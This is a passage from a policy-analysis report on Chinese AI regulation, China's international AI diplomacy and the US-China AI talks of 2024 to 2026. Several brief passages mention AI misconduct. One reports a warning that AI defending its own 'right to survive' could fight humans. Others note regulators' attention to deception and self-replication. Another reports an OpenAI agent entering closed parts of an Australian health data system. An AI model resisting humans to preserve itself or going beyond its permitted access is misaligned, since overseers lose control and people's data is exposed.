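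The final rules dropped guardians' right to delete chats, a change that also matches a published criticism. Geopolitechs had imagined a parent erasing years of conversation between a teenager and a virtual companion that was the teenager's only confidant. But the final rules also banned virtual partners for minors, which removed much of that problem, so the CAC may have considered the deletion clause unnecessary.

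The ban went well beyond the parental consent in the draft. In March, between the draft and the final rules, *Beware of AI's adverse effects on students, lawmakers warn* (Chen, 2026) reported that many legislators were voicing concern about students who relied on AI for homework or had become addicted to chatting with it. Journalists had also found that young people could easily get around the "minor modes" on companion apps, according to a state-media commentary on the ban (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that an official cited concerns about minors' mental health when the CAC issued the rules. Parents, legislators, journalists and officials could each have prompted the ban, and China already restricted children's use of video games.

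Companies are unlikely to have asked for fines. Jia and Long (2025), of the law firm Han Kun, had noticed that the draft contained no fines and wondered whether the final version would include them. Officials also seem to have lengthened the list of political offences.

Other ministries may be behind many of the other changes. The CAC issued the draft alone, but four more agencies signed the final rules, including the NDRC and MIIT, which both want AI adopted quickly. Their officials could have demanded a narrower scope and freer use of data even if no company had commented. The ban on imitating older users' relatives may have been dropped for similar reasons. A CAICT official, explaining the draft, noted that the State Council's AI+ plan calls for faster development of companion AI. The final rules encourage its use in elderly care and childcare.

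The CAC may also have asked for more than it expected to keep. A demanding draft lets a regulator make concessions and still get most of what it wants. Without the comments, the ministries' exchanges or an earlier internal draft, outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC was persuaded to make concessions or had planned them as a bargaining tactic. Knowing how many people commented would not settle the question either, because one email from a large developer may have counted for more than a thousand from parents.

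Criticism continued after the rules were final. In a Sun Yat-sen University journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argued that the central definitions still needed work and that the rules identified vulnerable users too crudely. They wanted regulators to consider a person's mental state and to assess risks in advance. They took for granted that the state should supervise these services.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

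China's first rules on generative AI went through a similar process. The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and issued the final version jointly with six other ministries on 13 July. The draft had covered developing generative AI products as well as using them to serve the public. Han Kun's marked-up comparison (2023) shows that the final text covers only services provided to the public, which left more room for research.

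The accounting firm PwC (2023) concluded that the CAC had fully absorbed feedback on the draft, noting that the final version dropped fines and the power to terminate a service. Zhong Lun (2023), a Chinese law firm, also found the final duties more restrained. Both firms advise businesses, so they were well placed to notice what made compliance easier. Their comparisons show that the text became more favourable to industry, but not how much of the change was due to public comments.

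In both cases the CAC wrote a strict draft by itself and issued a mostly softer version with other ministries, so bargaining inside government, rather than public consultation, could well explain the softening. Companies can't count on the final version being milder in every respect, however, because the 2023 rules lost their fines but the companion rules gained them.

### Could AI safety follow the path of climate change?

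These cases concern rules that officials had already decided to write. Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, asks how a danger that many officials consider somebody else's problem gets onto the agenda. In *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), he argues that Chinese leaders came to believe in climate change once they saw it as a threat to China.

China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on emissions. Its power grid could not keep up with its factories, and peak demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying what warming would do to China. In 2006 they reported that warming already threatened fragile ecosystems and the food supply. Clean technology became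 a core part of the five-year plan in 2011, and the conspiracy theory disappeared from public debate, perhaps partly because of censorship.

Chan concludes that officials could take large-scale AI risks seriously without believing that superintelligence is near, provided they see those risks as domestic. But Lee describes resistance in state media, which called the American slowdown proposals a "Cold War playbook", and The Straits Times found that warnings of AI doom seem remote and distinctly Western to many people in China.

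China's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly there in early 2026, supports Chan's argument. MIIT warned about it through its vulnerability database in February. By late March the national cybersecurity team and the Ministry of State Security had also issued warnings, and TC260 soon drafted a guide to using it safely. The security ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's nickname, drew more than a million views on Xiaohongshu. People in China were running the software on their own computers, so officials didn't need foreign advocates to alert them to the danger.

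The rules on AI companions suggest that a foreign concern can also become a domestic one without a crisis at home. Chinese policy discussions often cited the American lawsuit over a teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot, but no case in China was as well known. China had long had a policy against young people's addiction to games and the internet, and officials extended it to AI.

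There is no such existing policy to which measures against loss of control over AI could be added. The risk is also harder to demonstrate than climate change was in 2006, when scientists could measure droughts and harvests. A Chinese assessment could include incidents and test results, but experts would still disagree about what these imply for much more capable systems.

The economic incentives for cutting emissions and slowing AI also differ. China could reduce its dependence on imported oil and build a huge export industry while cutting emissions. Slowing AI development would offer no comparable reward and might leave China further behind the United States. Chan anticipates part of this objection, noting that energy security can't explain why China is moving away from coal, which it has in abundance. That is fair, but smog gave the government another reason to burn less coal.

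Chan's account also suggests that accepting a danger as real did not make China quick to accept limits. In 2007, the year after the national assessment, President Hu Jintao said that developing countries' first priority was economic growth. The *Qiushi* essay likewise warned about human survival but did not call for a slowdown.

Chan may also underrate how much foreign recognition can help. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a small group of Chinese scientists began raising AI safety in the late 2010s, and it became a legitimate policy subject in China partly because prominent Chinese figures attended the 2023 Bletchley summit and signed an international statement about extinction risk. The idea had foreign connections, but respected Chinese scientists presented it to officials. For AI, the climate comparison is useful for deciding who should make the argument and which harms to start with,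 but it is a poor guide to how fast policy will change.

### Real influence, or a way to collect information?

The companion rules changed too much for consultation to be a mere formality. The final text addressed several practical objections that people outside government had raised publicly, whichever channel those objections took to reach officials. Officials also have good reason to listen, because a rule that companies can't implement embarrasses the regulator and slows an industry the leadership wants to grow.

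But the same process also serves a government that wants information without opposition. Someone who emails the CAC can tell it what problems a rule will cause, but doesn't learn who else objected and has no right to a reply. The routes also favour people who already have standing. An executive can make the same point as a delegate, through a trade association and in a private meeting, whereas a user of companion apps can only send an email. Independent groups that might organise users or workers face the same legal limits as the rest of civil society.

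The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren called this combination "authoritarian deliberation" in 2011, meaning that officials invite argument about policy, and sometimes act on it, without giving up control over who decides. The description fits the AI cases well. Critics could question how a provider should handle a suicidal user, and that rule changed. But the requirement to follow core socialist values remained after both consultations, and the companion rules gained more political prohibitions.

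Officials can gather information from people and also be influenced by them, and which predominates seems to depend on the subject. People who say that a rule is costly, unclear or bad for children have a reasonable chance of being useful to the regulator, and a much better one than people who want to limit the regulator's own power. The Nanjing draft law would be a good test of this because it restricts the state's use of AI. If an official bill kept those restrictions and gave citizens a practical way to enforce them, it would be strong evidence that Chinese experts can help limit the government's power as well as help it regulate others.

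## How China's negotiating positions compare with views at home

Since 2023, Chinese diplomats have made largely the same requests of other governments: help for developing countries, respect for each state's sovereignty, open sharing of technology and an end to American restrictions on it. Their language on risk has changed more. Comparing these positions with the views of experts, companies and the public in China tests substantive representation. They match fairly closely on some issues, but on military AI there is hardly any independent opinion to compare.

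### What Beijing asks for

Four texts set out China's official position. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) is a statement of principles that Xi proposed. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) is a resolution that China drafted. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) was released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi opened the same conference a year later with *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), which makes four points, on openness and innovation, safety, cultural diversity, and global governance.

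| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2024 resolution | 2025 action plan | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A duty on developers | Absent | "Controllability" only | AI "always under human control" |
| Handling risk | Testing and rules tiered by risk | General mention of misuse and weak safeguards | Adds emergency response and sharing of threat information | Adds early warning and preventing loss of control |
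| Open source | Release AI on open-source terms | Consider benefits and risks | Open communities with safety guidelines | Encourage it |
| Technology restrictions | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | "Non-discriminatory business environment" | Reduce technology barriers | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept" |
| United Nations | Discuss a new institution within it | Central role in development cooperation | "Main channel" | "Important role", with WAICO beside it |
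| Military AI | "Prudent and responsible attitude" | Excluded | Absent | Absent |

Of the four texts, the UN resolution is the weakest guide to what Beijing wants, because China had to negotiate it. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, the resolution had more than 140 sponsors. It refers repeatedly to human rights, a term that appears in none of the other three texts. China probably accepted the term to win wide support.

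The 2025 action plan has a different weakness. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that it was issued under the conference's name and assigned no government body to carry it out. The plan doesn't mention human control, but Premier Li Qiang affirmed that principle when he opened the conference, so the omission doesn't mean China had dropped it. The 2026 conference's plan had clearer government backing. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the NDRC and other departments jointly issued it on the day of Xi's speech, with measures on computing power, data and open-source development.

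The speech's main addition on risk is the phrase "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identifies this as Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. In January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general. Xi also told countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary" risks (内生 and 衍生, in the official translation), meaning those that arise within the system itself and those that follow from its use. TC260 had already used the same two Chinese words as headings in version 2.0 of its framework, so the distinction may well have come from the technical regulators.

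Arcesati thinks the wording may show more worry about AI behaving unpredictably, but is not sure that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as foreign safety researchers do. "Controllable" (可控) has also referred to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, so a negotiator who hears that AI must be controllable should ask who is supposed to control it.

Political content is the first concern of regulators at home, but it is much less visible abroad, where it is framed as a matter of sovereignty. The 2023 initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". The technical concerns also appear in domestic documents. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, mostly government rules and company papers, and deliberately left out international declarations to see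 what each side said to its own people. They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, so their comparison doesn't cover the later language on loss of control.

### Human control and the pace of development

Chinese experts agree that people must keep control of AI, and companies accept this in their policies. No survey shows what the public thinks about it. The principle is broad enough that almost anyone could endorse it. Its supporters include both Zeng Yi, who fears superintelligence, and Wu Hequan, who thinks language models lack real perception.

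Experts disagree with officials more about enforcement. Zhou Hui wants the State Council to be able to suspend a dangerous system, and Zeng wants an international body with similar power. China does not propose giving anyone that authority in any of the four texts. Xi proposes laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which each country could handle on its own.

Chinese companies may care less about safety than their policies suggest. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard from Chinese developers and officials at the July conference. Graylin found that leading labs generally treated safety as regulatory compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo was more encouraged by the growing network of Chinese institutions that test advanced models. DeepSeek's December policy covers loss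 of control, which is evidence that at least one company has since gone further.

Chinese officials and most companies do not favour slowing AI development, experts are divided, and the wider public's view is unknown. No official text includes a pause or a limit on how capable models may become. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", which makes safety a condition of going fast. Zeng would accept slower progress, but most of the scholars who write about cooperation with Washington ask for smaller measures. Huawei's Eric Xu wants Chinese developers to speed up, while DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu seems to race because everyone else does. The elite students surveyed in 2024 leaned against a pause, but a third supported one, a view that Chinese diplomats don't express.

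### Export controls and open models

Chinese experts and companies share the government's opposition to American technology controls, but nobody has published a good measure of public opinion on them. According to ABC News, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, celebrated the 2024 resolution and praised the American role in getting it adopted, then strongly criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

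*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University, argues that export controls and rival technology alliances make cooperation harder and leave smaller countries less free to choose their own policies. Graylin heard that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as Chinese companies' chief grievance, and that their most common request was to be taken off the lists. Several people also told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power, because labs short of chips are more likely to test their models inadequately. Chip shortages may have that effect, but more chips would also let those labs train stronger models.

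There is less agreement on open models. Developers and officials promote them, and the online support for Liu's essay suggests that many technology workers do too, but Xiao Xi and some other experts worry about misuse. The government moved some way towards these experts' position in its 2025 plan, which called for safety guidelines in open-source communities.

Beijing's conduct has also become harder to reconcile with its complaints about technology restrictions. In July, the same month Xi praised open source, officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. Lab leaders told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models. Graylin suggests that the labs may not have known about the plans, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the limits may have been narrower than a general retreat from openness. Graylin and colleagues also report that foreign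 customers now drive growth in Chinese labs' sales, so export limits would set the companies' interests against the state's. Such limits would also weaken China's objection to countries that restrict technology in the name of national security.

### The United Nations and WAICO

Chinese experts mostly support a leading role for the UN. Chinese companies have said too little for their position to be clear. The public may mildly disagree with the experts, since it showed a slight preference for national rules in the seven-country survey.

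China's official position on the UN's role has become less clear. The 2025 plan called the UN the "main channel", while Xi's speech gave it an "important role" (重要作用 in the Chinese text). The change in wording may mean little by itself, but 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, had signed WAICO's founding agreement the day before the speech. The new organisation runs alongside the UN process, whose first Global Dialogue on AI Governance had met in Geneva less than two weeks earlier. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website in late November named both the UN and WAICO as platforms that countries should use, without ranking them.

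Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. Graylin thinks China intends it as a rival to existing bodies, but notes that its programme of training and access to computing power closely resembles that of a fund the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Beijing could keep its claim to support the UN if the programmes merged, but would have to choose between that claim and WAICO if they competed for members and money.

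The Fudan team still calls the UN the principal channel. Several of Graylin's contacts volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations would rather begin with just China and the United States.

Governments elsewhere also have different priorities from people outside government. The Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions from around the world. According to Graylin and colleagues, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments put capacity-building first. China's emphasis on capacity-building is fairly normal for a government.

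### Military AI

China has formally supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats there supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese position paper for the talks listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, operates without human involvement throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

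Few armies would want a weapon that met China's definition. A drone that chose its own targets would fall outside it if its operator could still recall the drone. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have roughly the features in that definition, and "acceptable" ones, which people control and can suspend at any time. This puts a useful principle on record, but it would leave most weapons now under development legal. In a broader 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked countries to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

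China's support for even voluntary texts has declined over the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, gives China's record as follows.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the final text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
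| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The Seoul refusal led to headlines such as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline is misleading, because the declaration was non-binding and covered much more than nuclear weapons. Two months later, China and the United States agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But in 2025 China, like every other nuclear-armed state, either abstained or voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

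The A Coruña text was moderate. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* lists human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing among the text's principles. China had already accepted human responsibility in its own papers. It may have objected to other clauses, to the forum, or to committing itself when the United States had not, but its refusal to sign doesn't alone show which.

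The CCW conference in November 2026 offers no better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says more than 100 states wanted new law. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and once one does, the others don't have to reveal whether they would have accepted a treaty. The November commentary on *Qiushi*'s website recommended long-term dialogue on restraining autonomous weapons, which is also well short of asking for a treaty.

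Writers in and around the People's Liberation Army (PLA) worry a good deal about whether military AI works. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare. The articles described poor military data, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders could not fully trust and that an enemy might deceive. In 2025 a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, argued that AI should help commanders and not replace their judgment. Another article in the paper called for research into the law and ethics of using humanoid robots on the battlefield, out of concern that they might kill indiscriminately. The PLA's first principle, that the Party commands the gun, also gives it a reason to distrust weapons outside human control.

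These worries are compatible with Lee's finding that the army's public doctrine contains little support for restraint. An officer who calls a system unreliable usually wants a better one, and perhaps a larger budget to build it. In the report to its 2022 national congress, the Party told the armed forces to develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. PLA writers therefore support human command and reliable equipment, but not a reduction in autonomous weapons. It would be better evidence of restraint if an officer argued publicly that the PLA should give up a weapon even if it worked.

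Officers with such doubts could hardly publish them, so the military's views on restraint can't be known. Civilian scholars such as Sun Chenghao agree with the official principle of human control and want more detailed limits on AI in nuclear command. Companies' views can't be known either. The public prefers national rules on AI in warfare, but its other views on military AI can't be determined because this is one of the subjects on which people are most likely to hide what they think.

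### Positions and opinion compared

| Issue | Official position | Experts | Companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI must always remain under it | Agree; some want stronger enforcement | Agree on paper; often a low priority | Cannot be read |
| Slowing development | No pause or limit | Divided | Mostly agree | Cannot be read; elite students leaned against a pause |
| Export controls and open models | Against foreign controls, for open source | Agree on controls; some fear misuse of open models | Agree; may oppose China's own export limits | Cannot be read |
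| Leading role for the UN | Supports one, alongside WAICO | Mostly agree; some would start with the United States | Cannot be read | May mildly disagree |
| Military use | Human control, with few firm commitments | Civilians agree and want more detail; officers cannot be read | Cannot be read | Cannot be read; prefers national rules |

The table's public column is nearly empty, so the agreement here is mostly between the government and two groups that can already reach officials. This agreement doesn't show whether Chinese diplomats represent the population well.

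### Does the state follow opinion or shape it?

Loss of control is the issue that best supports the view that the state follows opinion, at least expert opinion. Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet filter, warned in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could end up fighting humans. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected this and similar statements, and described those worried about human survival as an influential minority. TC260 took up deception and self-replication in 2024. Concordia AI reported that in July 2025, three months after briefing the Politburo, Zheng Nanning said publicly that AI in charge of its own training could move beyond human prediction and control. Xi's warning followed a year later.

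This sequence fits expert influence but doesn't prove it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and became more interested as those models caught up. Lu adds that leaders who want to sell AI abroad and help write the rules need to show that they share foreign concerns. Officials could have reached the same position for these reasons even if Zheng had never spoken.

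The state may also shape opinion, since it controls the press and can make some views risky to express. State media heavily attacked American slowdown proposals in September 2026, which may have increased hostility to them. But the elite students opposed a pause more than two years before that campaign. Years of official enthusiasm for technology could have influenced the students, as could the prospect of a good job in the field.

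Shared interests are the simplest explanation for why Beijing and Chinese AI developers both oppose chip controls. Developers who can't buy the best chips would probably object even if Beijing said nothing, though its official complaints make it safer and more patriotic to object loudly.

Repeated surveys could help distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could ask the same questions before and after a change in the official line. If opinion changed only afterwards, that would suggest the state was shaping it. If opinion changed first, and officials then accepted something they had resisted, that would suggest officials were following the public. Xi's speech would have been a good occasion for this comparison.

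Researchers could also describe the same proposal to two randomly assigned groups and tell only one of them that the government supports it. Higher support in the group that was told would show the effect of official approval. It would not show whether people had changed their minds or just become more careful about what they said, so the researchers would also need a list experiment.

The most useful evidence of whether companies influence the state's positions or follow them will come from a dispute in which their interests differ from the state's. China's limits on exporting its own models could lead to such a dispute. If developers argued against the limits and officials then relaxed them, the state would be following the companies, at least on that issue. If developers instead began to praise limits that lost them foreign customers, their support for Beijing's other positions would also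 be weaker evidence of their own views.

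## Who sits at the table in official talks

Official talks on AI between China and the United States have involved few people. Chinese diplomats led their side in 2024, but the vice-premier who handles trade took over in 2026. Published accounts of the talks name officials from both governments but no companies or independent scientists. Wider forums include more kinds of people, though the Chinese government still has a large say in who attends from China.

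### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The Americans had pushed for the talks. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the White House's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. It agreed after deciding that it had little to lose and that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership.

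The only meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, rather than the ministry's arms control department, which normally runs AI diplomacy. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT attended in support. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the U.S. side.

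According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the American delegation brought technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules.

This explanation is mostly persuasive, but four ministries with technical staff were also in the room. The problem was probably who led the delegation and what Beijing had told them to ask for, more than who was available. On chips, the delegation represented Chinese companies and most Chinese experts fairly well, since both oppose the controls. It represented scientists such as Zeng Yi much less well, and they would have had more to discuss with the Americans.

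Geopolitechs views the meeting more favorably than Singer does, describing it as a session for "setting up the table" at a tense time. The Chinese side apparently saw it as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had. By that standard, a polite meeting was a modest success, but there was no second one under Biden.

### The nuclear statement and the gap that followed

Biden and Xi discussed military AI themselves in November 2024, at the Lima summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. They affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together.

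Geopolitechs takes the statement to mean that AI may not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. That is a fair reading, but an AI system could still analyse warning data or recommend a response, and a person with five minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. The leaders set no rules for these uses and created no way to check compliance.

The statement came from top leaders, so nobody can say which Chinese officers or scientists were consulted. Civilian scholars such as Sun Chenghao want to build on it, but the army's view is unknown.

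Biden left office two months later, and the talks lapsed. Gewirtz says that senior figures in the new administration, including Vice President JD Vance, openly mocked AI safety, so the US government no longer wanted to talk. On AI, the two governments focused mostly on chip controls until spring 2026, when the administration concluded from Anthropic's Mythos model that dangerous cyber capabilities already existed.

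### The restart in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not yet made a formal announcement. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite and spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

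Lizzi Lee, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Beijing agreed because Chinese officials, who had first dismissed Mythos as hype, began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed. Matt Sheehan's impression, which he says is not based on inside information, was that the Americans were again the ones pushing.

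The next talks took place inside a trade negotiation. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end, despite its headline. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the session as the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, with He and Bessent as lead officials, according to China National Radio's *双方就人工智能进行首次对话* (2026) ("The two sides hold their first dialogue on AI"). It was the first only within that mechanism, and state television's own history of the talks, CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A turning point for China-US AI?"), begins with San Francisco and Geneva.

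He Lifeng has far more authority than the diplomat who led in Geneva, and can make trade concessions on the spot. Before becoming vice-premier, he ran the National Development and Reform Commission, which wants AI adopted quickly. The choice of forum makes it easier for either side to propose trading looser chip controls for safety promises, a bargain that Singer thinks Washington should refuse. It also puts economic officials in charge of a subject that the Cyberspace Administration of China and the security ministry partly oversee at home.

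Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September and made these talks more regular. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its announcement of a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

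Nobody has explained in public how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no statement of who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either government should do after an alert. Accounts of when it opened also conflict. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in a programme published on 5 October that he understood it was already running. But Bessent, who was in a better position to know, said in a November speech that the two countries were still setting it up. The Russian state agency Sputnik quoted the speech in *美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) ("The US and China start a new round of AI dialogue").

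In May, Sheehan said he had "very low expectations" for a hotline because he doubted that either side would call when something went wrong. Four months later the leaders agreed to one, but whether either side would use it is still untested.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In September Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) ("China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen"). APEC's leaders were due to meet there on 18 and 19 November.

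The two sides had partly different plans for the meeting. According to EconoTimes, Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appeared in China's public summary. The best public hint of Chinese plans is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September, so the details would have to wait. The post then suggests three tasks:

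- agree on categories and levels of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report
- put AI into the broader China-US relationship, with full Chinese participation and more countries heard

The post doesn't make clear whether these tasks came from the negotiators or from the account's own writers. The second task goes further than anything the two governments have announced, because it would create consequences for staying silent.

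On 19 November Xi and Trump held their third summit of the year. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). In the same account, Trump listed super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Vladimir Putin joined them for a separate three-way meeting on nuclear arms, according to ChinaTechNews' *APEC live* (2026).

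It is unclear whether the promised AI dialogue met separately. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") (Abiri, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, five days after the summit, still described it as due that month. Abiri proposes an agenda close to Bessent's, arguing that an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

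### How each government described the talks

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive"; raised misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; objected to restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement by 19 May; informal remarks about guardrails | Agreement on a dialogue between governments |
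| Washington, September 2026 | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; both leaders agreed to the new term | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; a spokesperson "respects" the American term |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump rejected global regulation of AI | Xi called for coordination; Trump wanted cooperation on super intelligence |

The difference in names is mostly harmless. Trump signed an order on 29 September that made "super intelligence" the American government's official term, and Beijing has been polite about the term but has not adopted it. Xinhua's September account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), has Trump speaking of 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. By November, Xinhua has him speaking of 超级智能, "super intelligence", while Xi keeps to the ordinary term.

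However, the names could make a written agreement ambiguous. A rule about "SI incidents" might cover every AI system, as Trump's order implies, or only the most advanced ones, as an ordinary reader would assume.

The two sides differ more seriously over where the talks might lead. China wants AI governance to run through international institutions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows the same split in November. American officials have therefore limited the agenda too, and a Chinese expert who wants an international body with enforcement powers would not persuade either delegation.

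### Who was missing

Chinese accounts name only a few of the people at each summit. Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng attended in both September and November, and Huang Kunming, the Party secretary of the host province, joined them in Shenzhen. Cai oversees the Party commission behind the CAC, and Wang runs foreign policy, so the content regulators and the diplomats each had a senior official present. None of the officials named leads the science ministry, MIIT, the security ministry or the armed forces, but both lists of names end with "and others", so some of those leaders may have attended.

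The absence of military representatives matters most for the incident channel. CCTV relays a CNN report that an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that officers noticed the mistake just before a boarding. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, worries that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A finance minister and a vice-premier for trade would not be the first to learn of either kind of incident. The military may have its own channel, but nobody has said how it would connect to this one.

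Companies were also absent from the talks, though they are usually the first to know when a model misbehaves. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered parts of an Australian government health data system that were closed to the public. According to CCTV, OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and told Australia on 10 September. A direct line between governments would not have shortened that delay, because governments can use it to pass on a warning only after a developer has found the problem and told its own government.

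American executives have informal access. Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sat at the top table at the state banquet for Xi. Chinese executives can talk to the commerce ministry at home, but there is no public sign that any of them advised He Lifeng on AI.

The American side has a representation problem too. Gewirtz doubts that ordinary Americans would rank chemical and biological weapons, which preoccupy many American safety specialists, among their top three worries about AI. A delegation of these specialists would bring useful knowledge to a meeting but would not represent the public's priorities.

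### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The United Nations created two bodies on AI in August 2025, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. Both deal only with civilian uses.

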